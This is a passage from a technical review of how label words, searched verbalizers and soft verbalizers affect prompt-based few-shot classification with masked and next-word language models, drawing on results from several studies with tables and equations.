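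The translator is trained on official task descriptions, because nobody has a true account of what each continuous prompt does. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, but it is a serious one for anyone looking for hidden behaviour, since nothing in the training would lead the translator to produce anything other than such descriptions. To test how far its output reflects the prompt rather than just naming the task, researchers could train some prompts on deliberately biased labels and check whether the translations mention the bias.

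## Whether the meaning of hand-chosen label words matters

Webson and Pavlick used "yes" and "no" as the label words in all their comparisons of templates. In another experiment they changed the label words, which affected accuracy much more than the meaning of the template did. This is probably because label words enter the calculation at a different point.

### How a label word affects the score

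Let h be the model's output vector at the blank, and w_v the vector that the word-predicting layer stores for vocabulary item v. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, write the raw score of a label word v as the product w_v · h. With two classes, the probabilities therefore depend on a single product:

$$\log \frac{q(\text{positive})}{q(\text{negative})} = (w_{\text{great}} - w_{\text{terrible}}) \cdot h$$

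The words of a template can change only h, and their effect on it passes through every layer of the network. The label words determine what the model compares h with. Swapping "great" and "terrible" changes the sign of the right-hand side and so reverses every answer a frozen model gives, which is a more predictable effect than any change to the template has.

An ordinary classifier uses nearly the same formula, but its vectors start out random. For a two-class task with RoBERTa-large, it has to learn 2,048 new numbers, often from a few dozen examples. Meaningful label words supply vectors that pretraining has already related to the task. The vectors for arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog" have little to do with the task, and those for reversed words point the wrong way. A tuned model should therefore learn fastest with meaningful words and slowest with reversed ones.

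### "Yes" and "no", "cat" and "dog"

Webson and Pavlick tried 13 pairs of label words on RTE, the two-class NLI dataset.

| Category | Label words for "follows" and "does not follow" |
| --- | --- |
| Yes and no | yes/no |
| Near-synonyms | true/false, positive/negative, right/wrong, correct/incorrect, agree/disagree, good/bad |
| Arbitrary | B/C, cat/dog, she/he |
| Reversed | no/yes, false/true, negative/positive |

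Both ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T0 learned fastest with "yes" and "no" as label words, noticeably more slowly with near-synonyms, and much more slowly with arbitrary or reversed words. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes"/"no" than with "no"/"yes", while the largest gap between any two kinds of template was about 10 points.

The 22.2-point gap comes from one template, the instructive one that worked best with ALBERT, so it may be smaller for a typical template. But when Webson and Pavlick combined all the templates with all the label words, the label words still mattered much more than the templates.

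The slow learning with reversed words is good evidence of sensitivity to meaning. "No"/"yes" contains the same two words as "yes"/"no", so the words' frequency, length and spelling can't explain the difference. The result is somewhat surprising, because ALBERT scored barely above chance on NLI without training, and reversing the answers of a model at chance should make no difference. The untrained model may favour one word for nearly every input, but favour it more strongly when the hypothesis follows. Its accuracy would then be about 50%, although its scores would contain useful information. A few examples could correct the overall preference, but with reversed words the model would also have to unlearn the difference in how strongly it favours the word.

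T0 often did much better with misleading templates and "yes"/"no" labels than with instructive templates and arbitrary label words. For example, it learned substantially faster from "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?" with "yes" and "no" than from "Based on the previous passage, is it true that…" with "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick conclude that the label words override the meaning of the template. They would expect the opposite from people, who could work out after a few tries that "cat" means yes.

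That comparison is somewhat unfair to the instructive template, which is a yes/no question with no instruction to answer "cat". A model that understood the question perfectly would predict "yes", and its scores for "cat" and "dog" might carry no information. So the result shows that label words have a strong effect, but not that T0 failed to understand the template.

Webson and Pavlick also cite an experiment in which adults learned an arbitrary link between quantities and shapes and reached 60% accuracy within 18 trials. With many of the arbitrary label words, the models struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples. But judging which of two groups has more items is much easier than NLI, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly people would learn to answer NLI questions with "cat" and "dog".

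### The same test on film reviews

Gao and colleagues tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2 with 16 examples per class, using the template "[review] It was [MASK]." The table shows mean accuracy over five training sets.

| Label words for positive and negative | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| great/terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| good/bad | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| cat/dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog/cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
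| terrible/great | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| None (ordinary classifier) | 81.4 | 3.8 |

The order is as expected, but the differences are much smaller than on RTE. "Cat"/"dog" was only 1.2 points behind "great"/"terrible", and even the reversed words did no worse than an ordinary classifier. The five-point gap between "cat"/"dog" and "dog"/"cat" may be due to chance, given how much the results varied. These words also may not be wholly arbitrary here, since "dog" is slang for a bad film.

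Label words mattered more on SNLI, which has three classes. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 60.6% when the words were rotated so that "Maybe" stood for a hypothesis that follows, "No" for an unrelated one and "Yes" for a contradiction. An ordinary classifier scored 48.4%.

Smaller models give similar results on SST-2. *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner* (2022) reports that "great"/"terrible" and "good"/"bad" always beat "dog"/"cat" and the reversed pair "terrible"/"great", with both RoBERTa-base and ELECTRA-base. ELECTRA is pretrained to detect replaced words.

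### Differences between words with similar meanings

On NLI, "yes"/"no" worked better than near-synonyms such as "agree"/"disagree", and the gap closed only at 256 examples, so meaning isn't all that matters. A reader of these prompts could correctly guess that "yes"/"no" would beat "cat"/"dog", but would have little reason to expect such a large gap between "yes" and "true".

Webson and Pavlick also found in preliminary tests that "unclear" was the best label word for the neutral class in three-class NLI, ahead of "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "sometimes" and "neither". They found that, for the same input, GPT-3 often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" but "Yes" a lower probability than "No", so the predicted class depended on capitalization.

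The effect isn't universal, as "good"/"bad" was practically as accurate as "great"/"terrible" on SST-2. There are several possible reasons why it appears on NLI.

**Word frequency.** Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that BERT's word-predicting layer favours common words regardless of the input. In this layer, the score for word v is

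$$\text{score}(v) = w_v \cdot \tilde{h} + w_v \cdot b + c_v$$

where b is a fixed vector, c_v is a fixed number for each word, and h̃ is the part of the output vector that depends on the text. The researchers removed b from BERT-base and compared the model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training text. The KL divergence between the two rose from 0.20 to 0.39, so b makes common words more probable and rare ones less so. Removing the other fixed terms had a weaker effect.

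These fixed terms can favour one label word over the other, but they can't easily explain why one pair works better than another. The classifier compares only the two words in a pair, so if both are equally common, their fixed terms roughly cancel. Being common therefore doesn't give "yes" and "no" an advantage over "agree" and "disagree".

Word frequency could also matter, since common words might, for example, have better-trained vectors, but a preliminary test by Webson and Pavlick counts against it as the main explanation. They compared very common arbitrary pairs, such as "she"/"he" and "the"/"a", with rarer pairs, such as "cake"/"piano", and found no consistent difference.

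**Prior probability in the blank.** A word can be common in general but unlikely in a particular blank. *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* (2021) expands each class into a large set of label words. It estimates each word's prior by averaging the word's probability over many inputs, and reports a "drastic difference" between these priors. It then discards words with very low priors and uses the priors of the rest to correct the predictions.

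The simplest correction is to divide each probability by its prior. Suppose "yes" has a prior of 0.03 and "no" a prior of 0.003, and that for one input the model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.008. Without correction, the prediction is "yes", with 71% of the combined probability. But 0.02 is lower than usual for "yes", and 0.008 is much higher than usual for "no". Division gives 0.67 for "yes" and 2.67 for "no", so the prediction becomes "no", with 80% of the total.

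*Language Models in the Loop* (2022) estimates the priors from five empty or meaningless inputs instead, including "N/A" and "NULL".

The best evidence that priors matter comes from frozen models, such as the GPT-2 model Shi and colleagues used. This kind of correction helped it greatly on film reviews but barely on Amazon reviews. Priors are a less convincing explanation for tuned models, because correcting an imbalance between two words means adjusting a single number. That should take only a few examples, yet the gap between "yes"/"no" and its near-synonyms persisted with many more.

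"Yes" is a natural answer to "Are we justified in saying that…?", but "agree" and "good" are not. These near-synonyms of "yes" are therefore less synonymous in context, and some of the model's apparent sensitivity to the particular word may be sensitivity to meaning and grammar. If so, a template that asks for the near-synonyms should improve performance. Webson and Pavlick added hints such as "True or false?" to their templates, but performance often dropped. This is evidence against the explanation, although a masked model might just fail to use the hint.

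None of these explanations accounts well for the gap on NLI. A useful experiment would measure each pair's frequency and its priors in each template, then check which best predicts how fast a model learns.

### First names as label words

Le Scao and Rush measured how many training examples meaningful label words are worth. They replaced words such as "yes", "no" and "maybe" with random first names, a mapping they call a null verbalizer, and tuned RoBERTa-large as before. The names have no connection to the task until the model learns one in training.

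The table shows the average advantage in training examples, with standard deviations. A negative number means a disadvantage. The table omits MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, because the ordinary classifier never learned it.

| Task | Usual words over ordinary classifier | First names over ordinary classifier | Usual words over first names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 | 150 ± 252 |
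| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 | 299 ± 81 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 | 404 ± 68 |
| CommitmentBank | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 | 78 ± 2 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 | −354 ± 166 |

Using first names as label words removed 87% of the prompt's advantage on CommitmentBank, which has only 250 examples, but about 4% on MNLI, which has nearly 400,000. Le Scao and Rush conclude that meaningful label words matter most when data is scarce, and that with more data the model adapts to whatever words it is given.

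In the last column, meaningful words saved between about 80 and 400 examples on every dataset except WiC, and they saved no more on the largest dataset than on the smaller ones. This saving is most of the prompt's benefit on a small dataset but a tiny part of it on MNLI, where the prompt has other advantages.

On RTE, the model with first names needed more examples than an ordinary classifier. This fits Webson and Pavlick's finding that ALBERT learns slowly with arbitrary words on the same dataset. On WiC, first names apparently beat the usual words, but this result depends on how the runs are combined. Le Scao and Rush normally report the best run at each training size. When they used the mean instead, the difference on WiC shrank to 10 ± 104 examples, while the usual words stayed ahead on the other four tasks.

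Le Scao and Rush credit the template for the advantage that remains when the label words are first names. But some of that advantage probably comes from the fill-in-the-blank format, since Logan and colleagues' models kept an advantage even without template words.

### How tuning overwrites a word's association

Suppose a frozen model scores "great" at 6 and "terrible" at 4 for a favourable review. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which depends on the verbalizer:

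| Label word for positive | Probability of the correct class | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| great | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| An arbitrary word that scores the same as its rival | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| terrible | 0.12 | 2.13 |

A training step changes the output vector h according to the gradient of this loss. If p is the probability of the correct class, u its label word and u′ the other label word, then each step moves h in the direction

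$$(1 - p)\,(w_u - w_{u'})$$

With the usual words, 1 − p is 0.12, so training changes very little. Reversing the words raises 1 − p to 0.88, and the step pushes h away from "great" and towards "terrible". The push weakens only as the model comes to prefer "terrible" after praise. Training also changes the label words' vectors, moving w_u towards h and w_u′ away from it.

On an easy task, a few dozen training examples can be enough to override the meaning of the label words. The frozen RoBERTa-large in *RLPrompt* scored 82.8% on SST-2 with the template "It was [MASK]." and would have scored about 17% with the label words swapped. After training on only 32 examples, Gao and colleagues' model reached 83.2% with swapped words, using "terrible" as the label for favourable reviews.

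On RTE, ALBERT did far worse with reversed words after training on the same number of examples. It had to learn most of the NLI task as well as which label each word now stood for, whereas RoBERTa could already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and mainly had to reverse its answers.

Tuning can also change the model's general preference for common words. When Kobayashi and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the rank correlation between words' bonuses from b and their frequencies in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

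### Flipped labels in next-word models

Large next-word models can learn a task from solved examples in their input, without any change to their weights. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that giving these examples random labels hardly reduced accuracy. Labels may still matter, because random labels follow no other rule that a model could learn, so it can ignore how they are paired with the examples and rely on what the label words mean.

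Consistently flipped labels are a harder test. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class with the labels swapped, such as "positive" for "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the flipped labels would score close to 0%. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, while one large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Models tuned to follow instructions were less likely to adopt the flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further tuning with arbitrary symbols as labels restores the ability to follow flipped labels.

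More recent small models often have accuracy between what the two rules would produce. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), eight flipped examples reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SST-2 from 92.5% to 47.4%. The paper takes this as evidence that small models can't override what labels mean, and reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no prediction can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

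Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separated the two influences. They gave Qwen3 models 12 examples labelled with natural words, such as "animal" and "food", and then the same examples with the words exchanged. The margin is the log-probability of the label that the examples support, minus that of the other label. If m is the margin with natural labels and m′ the margin with exchanged ones, then

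$$R = \frac{m + m'}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{m - m'}{2}$$

R is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and P the part that follows the meaning of the words.

| Model size (parameters) | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | Margin with exchanged labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.05 |

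As models get larger, the usual meanings of label words influence them more strongly, but the influence of the examples grows faster. Larger models therefore follow flipped labels better.

Examples can also almost rule out a meaningful label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked models to classify descriptions of dogs and cats after eight examples labelled with nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% for descriptions of dogs. A verbalizer similarly restricts a masked model's answers, but the restriction is part of the formula, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

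Written definitions have much less influence than examples. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model definitions of political categories but attached each definition to the wrong category name. On news reports of protests, the model's answers matched the original meaning of the names 55.8% of the time and the supplied definitions 10.8% of the time. This resembles Webson and Pavlick's finding that label words matter more than the template, though their models were much smaller and their templates used questions instead of explicit definitions. Tuning the Mistral model on correctly labelled examples made its answers match the original meanings even more often, but relabelling the examples in its input did change its predictions.

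## Label words found by search or replaced by vectors

People usually choose label words for their meaning, but label words can instead be found by searching for words that separate the classes in a set of labelled examples. For some classes the search returns words that a reader would have picked, but for others it returns word fragments and surnames. Even then, the resulting classifier is often about as accurate as one that uses hand-picked words.

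### Scoring words with a classifier

AutoPrompt picks its label words before it searches for trigger tokens, while every trigger position still holds a mask token. Shin and colleagues did this in two steps. They first trained a logistic classifier to predict the class y from h, the model's output vector at the blank:

$$p(y \mid h) = \frac{e^{u_y \cdot h + \beta_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{u_{y'} \cdot h + \beta_{y'}}}$$

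Here u_y is a trained vector and β_y a trained number for each class. They then put w_v, the stored vector of vocabulary item v, in the place of h:

$$s(y, v) = p(y \mid w_v)$$

The k items with the highest scores for a class become its label words, and the probability of the class is the sum of their probabilities in the blank. A word scores well in the blank when h points in the direction of w_v, and a class scores well when h points in the direction of u_y, so if w_v and u_y point the same way, the word should become more probable whenever the class does.

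Neither step favours real words or checks whether the model would ever put the word in the blank. Suppose vectors have two dimensions, u is (1, 0) for the positive class and (−1, 0) for the negative class, and both β are zero. A word with the vector (2, 0) scores 0.982 for the positive class. A word fragment with the vector (3, 6) scores higher, at 0.998, although its larger component is in the second dimension, which has nothing to do with sentiment. Anything in the text that affects the second dimension would also change the fragment's score in the blank.

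For film reviews, the search found a mixture of words that fit their class and words that did not. For BERT it found "extraordinary", "partnership" and "##bla" for positive reviews (## marks a token that continues a word), and "worse", "persisted" and "unconstitutional" for negative ones. The mixture was more uneven for NLI. The table shows the words found for BERT on the balanced version of SICK-E, with the precision for each class (the percentage of the model's predictions of that class that were right).

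| Class | BERT's label words | BERT's precision | RoBERTa's precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | Nobody, nobody, nor | 74.9 | 84.9 |
| Entailment (the hypothesis follows) | ##found, ##ways, Agency | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Neutral | ##ponents, ##lary, ##uated | 36.8 | 57.3 |

### Whether readable words make a class easier

Only the words for contradiction are readable, and contradiction also has the highest precision. Shin and colleagues suggest that AutoPrompt may be more accurate for concepts that are easy to express with natural label words.

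The pattern could also arise without the label words having any effect. If contradiction is easy to recognise, the model's vectors at the blank will differ clearly between contradictions and other pairs, giving the search a clear direction to follow when choosing words. The ease of recognising contradiction would then produce both the readable words and the high precision.

Another result from the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the averaged output vectors of frozen models, with no blank and no label words. With BERT's vectors, the classifier separated contradiction from entailment with 91.9% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 49.5% when neutral pairs were included. AutoPrompt's accuracy with BERT fell from 85.7% to 55.4% with the same change. Neutral pairs are therefore hard to recognise even without label words. The linear classifier's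 results don't include precision for each class, so we can't tell from them whether contradiction is also easier to recognise than entailment.

The label words "Nobody" and "nor" suggest a possible reason that contradiction is easy. In the paper's example, the premise is "Two dogs are wrestling and hugging" and the hypothesis is "There is no dog wrestling and hugging". If many contradictions in the dataset contain "no", these label words may reflect the negation in the text, and a model could do well by detecting negation without comparing the two sentences.

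AutoPrompt also accepts label words that a person chose in advance, so researchers could test directly whether readable label words cause the accuracy. They could give entailment a readable word such as "Yes", give contradiction a fragment, and search for new trigger tokens. If they do, precision should rise for entailment and fall for contradiction.

### Comparing one class with the rest

*Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Schick, Schmid and Schütze, 2020) introduces PETAL, a method of searching for label words to use with PET. PETAL treats each class separately and looks for a word that distinguishes that class's examples from all the others. This avoids searching every set of label words for the one that makes the training labels most probable, which would involve more than 10¹⁴ sets for a vocabulary of 50,000 items and three classes.

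Let q_v(x) be the probability of word v in the blank for input x, with the whole vocabulary as competitors. After weighting the two groups of examples equally, the ordinary cross-entropy loss for class y is

$$L_{\text{CE}}(v) = -\underset{x \in y}{\text{avg}} \log q_v(x) \; - \; \underset{x \notin y}{\text{avg}} \log\big(1 - q_v(x)\big)$$

The second term should penalise words that also fit the other classes, but it hardly does. In a large vocabulary nearly every word has a probability close to zero, so 1 − q is close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0. The first term then decides the result, and it rewards any word that is probable in the blank. Schick and colleagues therefore replaced each probability with a ratio:

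$$L_{\text{LR}}(v) = -\underset{x \in y}{\text{avg}} \log \frac{q_v(x)}{1 - q_v(x)} \; + \; \underset{x \notin y}{\text{avg}} \log \frac{q_v(x)}{1 - q_v(x)}$$

The following invented probabilities for a "science" class show the difference. In both cases the lowest loss wins.

| Word | Probability, science texts | Probability, other texts | Cross-entropy loss | Ratio loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
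| the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.00 |
| scientist | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | −4.62 |
| phylogen | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 13.82 | −6.91 |

Cross-entropy selects "the", which distinguishes the classes no better than chance. The ratio ranks "scientist" above "the", but it ranks the fragment "phylogen" first because it compares each word only with itself across classes and ignores how rare the word is.

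The real searches gave similar results. They used five questions per class from Yahoo Questions, which has ten topics. Searching by cross-entropy returned "the", "reader" and "Your" for nearly every topic, while searching by the ratio returned "PLoS", "biomedical" and "phylogen" for science. The researchers then restricted the candidates to real words that are frequent in the task's texts and fairly probable in the blank for the given class, and the words for science became "scientists", "Physics" and "scientist". Much of the readability of PETAL's label words therefore comes from this filter, which AutoPrompt lacks.

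With 50 examples from MNLI, PETAL found these words:

- **Contradiction:** but, yet, whereas, except, unless, unfortunately, However
- **Entailment:** Yes, Yeah, Sure, Clear, but also Register, Computer, Alan, Howard
- **Neutral:** she, he, both, god, meaning, ok, Abdul, Georgia, ad, significant

The researchers accept that the search found no sensible label words for the neutral class. But this did little damage. After tuning with PET, the model scored 62.4% on MNLI with the searched words, compared with 63.9% with hand-chosen words and 49.2% with random ones. This may be because the classifier only compares scores. If the words for contradiction and entailment both score low, the classifier picks "neutral" whatever that class's words are, as long as their scores stay fairly steady.

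PETAL's improvement over random words varies with the task. On Yahoo Questions, random words scored 47.0%, PETAL 62.9% and hand-chosen words 66.2%. On AG News, which has only four topics, the figures were 83.4%, 84.2% and 86.3%.

### Searched words before and after tuning

PET tunes the model, so its accuracy doesn't show how well the label words worked before tuning. In *Automatic Multi-Label Prompting*, Wang, Xu and McAuley (2022) compared several searches for label words on both frozen and tuned RoBERTa-large, using the same hand-written templates and 16 training examples per class.

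Their own method, AMuLaP, is simpler than PETAL. For each class, it averages each word's probability in the blank over the class's examples. It then assigns each word to the class where its average is highest and keeps the k most probable words for each class. Choosing words with high probability excludes most rare words and fragments, and limiting each word to one class prevents "the" from representing every class. Like AutoPrompt, AMuLaP adds up the probabilities of a class's words.

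The table shows accuracy in percent. "Several" means that the researchers chose the number of words using held-out examples.

| Label words | SST-2, frozen | SST-2, tuned | MNLI, frozen | MNLI, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-chosen, one per class | 83.6 | 92.7 | 50.8 | 68.3 |
| PETAL, cross-entropy | 75.6 | 92.6 | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| PETAL, ratio | 85.3 | 92.9 | 38.6 | 64.0 |
| AMuLaP, one | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.5 | 67.7 |
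| AMuLaP, several | 87.0 | 93.2 | 50.8 | 70.6 |
| Random, one | – | 89.0 | – | 52.6 |
| Random, several | – | 92.1 | – | 58.8 |

Tuning hides large differences between label words. On SST-2, accuracy with the frozen model ranges from 68.8% to 87.0% depending on the label words, but after tuning, all the choices except single random words score within about a point of each other. On MNLI, PETAL's ratio words were barely better than guessing in the frozen model but reached 64.0% after tuning. High accuracy in a tuned model is therefore poor evidence that its label words suited the model before tuning.

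Meaning still helped on the harder task, MNLI, where single random words scored 15 points below AMuLaP's single words even after tuning. But on CoLA, the grammaticality test, random words scored 31.0, where 100 is perfect, compared with 18.3 for AMuLaP and 9.3 for "correct" and "incorrect". All these scores varied widely between training sets.

Wang and colleagues also tested readability. They shuffled together the ten words per class that each of four methods had found for SST-2 and asked one person to mark the suitable ones. The annotator rejected only three of AMuLaP's 20 words. When PETAL used cross-entropy, its list for negative reviews included "great", "amazing" and "good", because those words fit "It was [MASK]." after almost any review.

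This is a small test on the easiest task. AMuLaP's label words for grammatical sentences on CoLA were "why", "true", "her" and "amazing", which few annotators would have approved. For one paraphrase task, its top label word for "equivalent" was the end-of-text marker.

### Words that make sense afterwards

*Do Prompts Solve NLP Tasks Using Natural Language?* compared fluent templates with task-related schemas, and it also compared three kinds of label word. The first kind was chosen by hand. The second came from a search designed by Gao and colleagues, which shortlists words that are probable in the blank and keeps the combination that works best after tuning. The third consisted of new tokens added to the vocabulary, one per class, which started with random vectors and so had no meaning before training.

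The table shows accuracy in percent with the fluent templates.

| Dataset | Training examples | Hand-chosen | Searched | New tokens | Ordinary classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 16 per class | 92.6 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 81.4 |
| Customer reviews | 16 per class | 90.7 | 90.2 | 86.5 | 75.8 |
| MPQA (opinions) | 16 per class | 84.5 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| TREC (type of answer) | 16 per class | 85.8 | 88.7 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
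| MPQA (opinions) | All | 89.8 | 90.8 | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| TREC (type of answer) | All | 96.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 97.4 |

MPQA has the widest gap of the eight datasets. With 16 examples per class, new tokens scored 11 points lower there than meaningful label words and only slightly better than an ordinary classifier. On SST-2 they scored about one point lower than meaningful label words and ten points higher than the ordinary classifier, so nearly all of the prompt's advantage on that dataset came from something other than meaningful label words.

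With all the training data, the gap disappeared on MPQA and most other datasets. The exception is TREC, where new tokens scored 12 points lower than hand-chosen words. But with a schema as the template, both scored 97.2% on the same data, so an unlucky training run is a likelier cause of the TREC gap than the new tokens' lack of meaning.

The paper concludes that searched words give better results than words people can understand. With schemas and few examples, searched words led on seven of the eight datasets. With fluent templates they led on only three, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

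The paper also observes that the searched words are not "totally nonsense". With the schemas, the search chose "pure" for positive film reviews and "dead" for negative ones, and "Nil" for subjective sentences and "unknown" for objective ones. The researchers call such pairs of word and class loosely connected synonyms. They explain the last pair by saying that "unknown" and "objective" both refer to something outside one's mind, and propose that effective label words should agree with human intuition.

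An explanation like this is too easy to produce. If the search had returned the words the other way round, one could say that a subjective judgement is "unknown" to everybody else. The explanation also leaves out "Nil", which means nearly the same as "unknown" when it marks a missing entry in a form. If that is the sense here, the words' meanings can't separate the classes, yet the pair scored 91.9%, compared with 91.4% for "subjective" and "objective".

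With the fluent template, the search chose "obvious" and "murder" for the same two classes. The objective sentences in this dataset come from film plot summaries, in which murders are common. If that is why the search chose "murder", the word reflects the source of the sentences, not their objectivity. This explanation was also devised after seeing the result, so it deserves the same suspicion.

A fair test would show people each pair of words and the names of the two classes, and ask which word belongs to which class. Most people would surely get "exquisite" and "disgusting" right, and probably "brilliant" and "blah". They would have to guess for "Nil" and "unknown", and for "c" and "N", which the search found for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. People would match the sentiment words much more easily than the rest, so the proposed rule seems to describe sentiment rather than label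 words in general.

### Many words per class

A single word often covers only part of a class. "Science" is a good label word for a question about science, but the model may assign a higher probability to "physics" or "maths" in the blank, and a verbalizer with one word doesn't count those. PETAL's label words for computers included both "hardware" and "software", which together cover more of the topic than either alone.

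Extra label words helped AMuLaP most when the model was frozen. They raised accuracy on SST-2 from 68.8% to 87.0% in the frozen model, and from 92.6% to 93.2% in the tuned one. Even random words worked better in groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that each extra word acts like another training example because it pairs a text with another correct answer. This could explain the gain after tuning, but not the larger gain in the frozen model, where the extra words more likely helped by averaging out a few badly chosen ones.

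*Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* uses far more label words, over 100 per class, collected from a website of related words and from lists of positive and negative terms. For politics these include "government" and "diplomatic", but also "aristotle". Adding so many words without checking them hurts performance. On AG News with a frozen RoBERTa-large, the class names alone scored 75.1%, and the expanded lists scored 55.5%.

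Most of the damage came from differences in the words' prior probabilities. Dividing by the priors brought the expanded lists to 81.4%. But the same correction raised the class names alone to 79.9%, so the extra words added only 1.5 points.

Removing words with low priors or low relevance then raised accuracy to 84.8%. To measure relevance, the method records each word's probability in the blank for 200 unlabelled texts and compares the pattern with that of each class name. If r(v, y) is the cosine between the pattern of word v and that of the name of class y, the method keeps v only if

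$$\frac{r(v, y)}{\text{average of } r(v, y') \text{ over the other classes}} \geq 1$$

This filter does not use dictionary meaning. It would keep "aristotle" as a word for politics if the model tended to assign higher probabilities to "aristotle" and "politics" in the same texts.

The benefit shrinks as labelled data grows. With one example per class, the expanded lists scored 83.7% and the class names 80.0%. With 20 examples per class, the scores were 87.2% and 86.5%.

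A person can check every word in a long list and object to "aristotle", but can't tell from the list which words decided a particular case. The prediction depends on an average over more than 100 scores, and when there are training examples, the method also learns a weight for each word.

Two later methods use the class names to keep the added words relevant. *Label-Aware Automatic Verbalizer for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Thaminkaew, Lertvittayakumjorn and Vateekul, 2023) puts the class name into the template during the search, as in "[text] It was business and [MASK]." People tend to join similar things with "and", so the model should supply words related to the class. The method returns to the ordinary template for training and testing.

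The table shows the words that best separated each class of AG News from the others after training on four examples per class. The third column comes from NPPrompt, which picks the words whose embeddings are closest to that of the class name.

| Class | AMuLaP | NPPrompt | Search with "and" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | time, revenge, history | sports, Sports, sport | life, pride, culture |
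| Business | to, 50, 2020 | business, Business, businesses | money, profit, people |
| Technology | timing, speed, security | technology, technologies, Technology | innovation, security, safety |

Thaminkaew and colleagues consider all the top words from their search related to the classes. That seems generous for "life" under sports, or for "family", which ranked fourth under business. Their words are still clearly more plausible than AMuLaP's, and they worked better, with an F1 score of 81.1 against 71.6. NPPrompt's list is the easiest to read and scored 79.9. The class name alone scored 79.1, so repeating it in several spellings added little. With 32 examples per class, all four scored between 86.0 and 87.7.

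*Manual Verbalizer Enrichment for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Nguyen, Tomeh and colleagues, 2024) extended NPPrompt to tuned models. They gave each class name its 15 nearest neighbours and adjusted the neighbours' weights during training. On three English and two French datasets, with 32 labelled examples in total, average accuracy rose from 75.4% with the class names alone to 78.3% with the neighbours added. More than two thirds of that gain came from one private collection of French press articles. With no labelled examples, the class names alone did slightly better.

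The study also tested PETAL and a verbalizer made of trained vectors. Average accuracy across the four verbalizers ranged from 69.2% to 78.3% with 32 examples, and from 82.3% to 83.4% with 128, by which point PETAL had overtaken the class names. For this kind of task, the choice of label words evidently matters little for accuracy once a model has about a hundred labelled examples.

### Vectors instead of words

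A soft verbalizer gives up label words and trains one vector per class. The score of class y is the product of its vector and the output vector at the blank:

$$\text{score}(y) = c_y \cdot h$$

A label word's score has the same form, with the word's stored vector in place of c_y. Tuning the model also changes the label words' vectors, so a soft verbalizer that starts from the vectors of the class names is almost the same as a hand-chosen verbalizer in a tuned model. *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning* reports almost the same results for both with five examples per class on AG News, 82.8% for the soft verbalizer and 82.7% for the class names.

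Starting from random vectors reduced the soft verbalizer's accuracy to 63.4%. With ten examples per class, it scored 85.0% when started from class names and 77.4% when started from random vectors. Most of a soft verbalizer's accuracy with few examples therefore comes from the words it replaced. This doesn't make the trained vectors readable, because although the nearest word to a trained vector may still be the class name, *Prompt Waywardness* showed for templates that vectors with the same nearest words can make a model do very different things.

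Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning*, tried to learn better vectors without any help from words. They map the output vector at the blank to a shorter vector z = Wh, with 128 dimensions, and give each class a prototype c_y in the same space. The probability of a class depends on the cosine between the two:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\cos(z,\, c_y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\cos(z,\, c_{y'})}}$$

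The training loss has two parts. One pulls texts of the same class together and pushes texts of different classes apart, and the other pulls each prototype towards the texts of its class. Each prototype becomes a kind of average of its examples, so even a handful of texts is enough to form one.

| Verbalizer | AG News, 1 per class | AG News, 16 per class | Yahoo, 1 per class | Yahoo, 16 per class |
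| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-chosen words | 76.7 | 84.7 | 50.2 | 58.8 |
| PETAL | 41.5 | 83.4 | 27.4 | 59.7 |
| Soft, random start | 49.8 | 80.6 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
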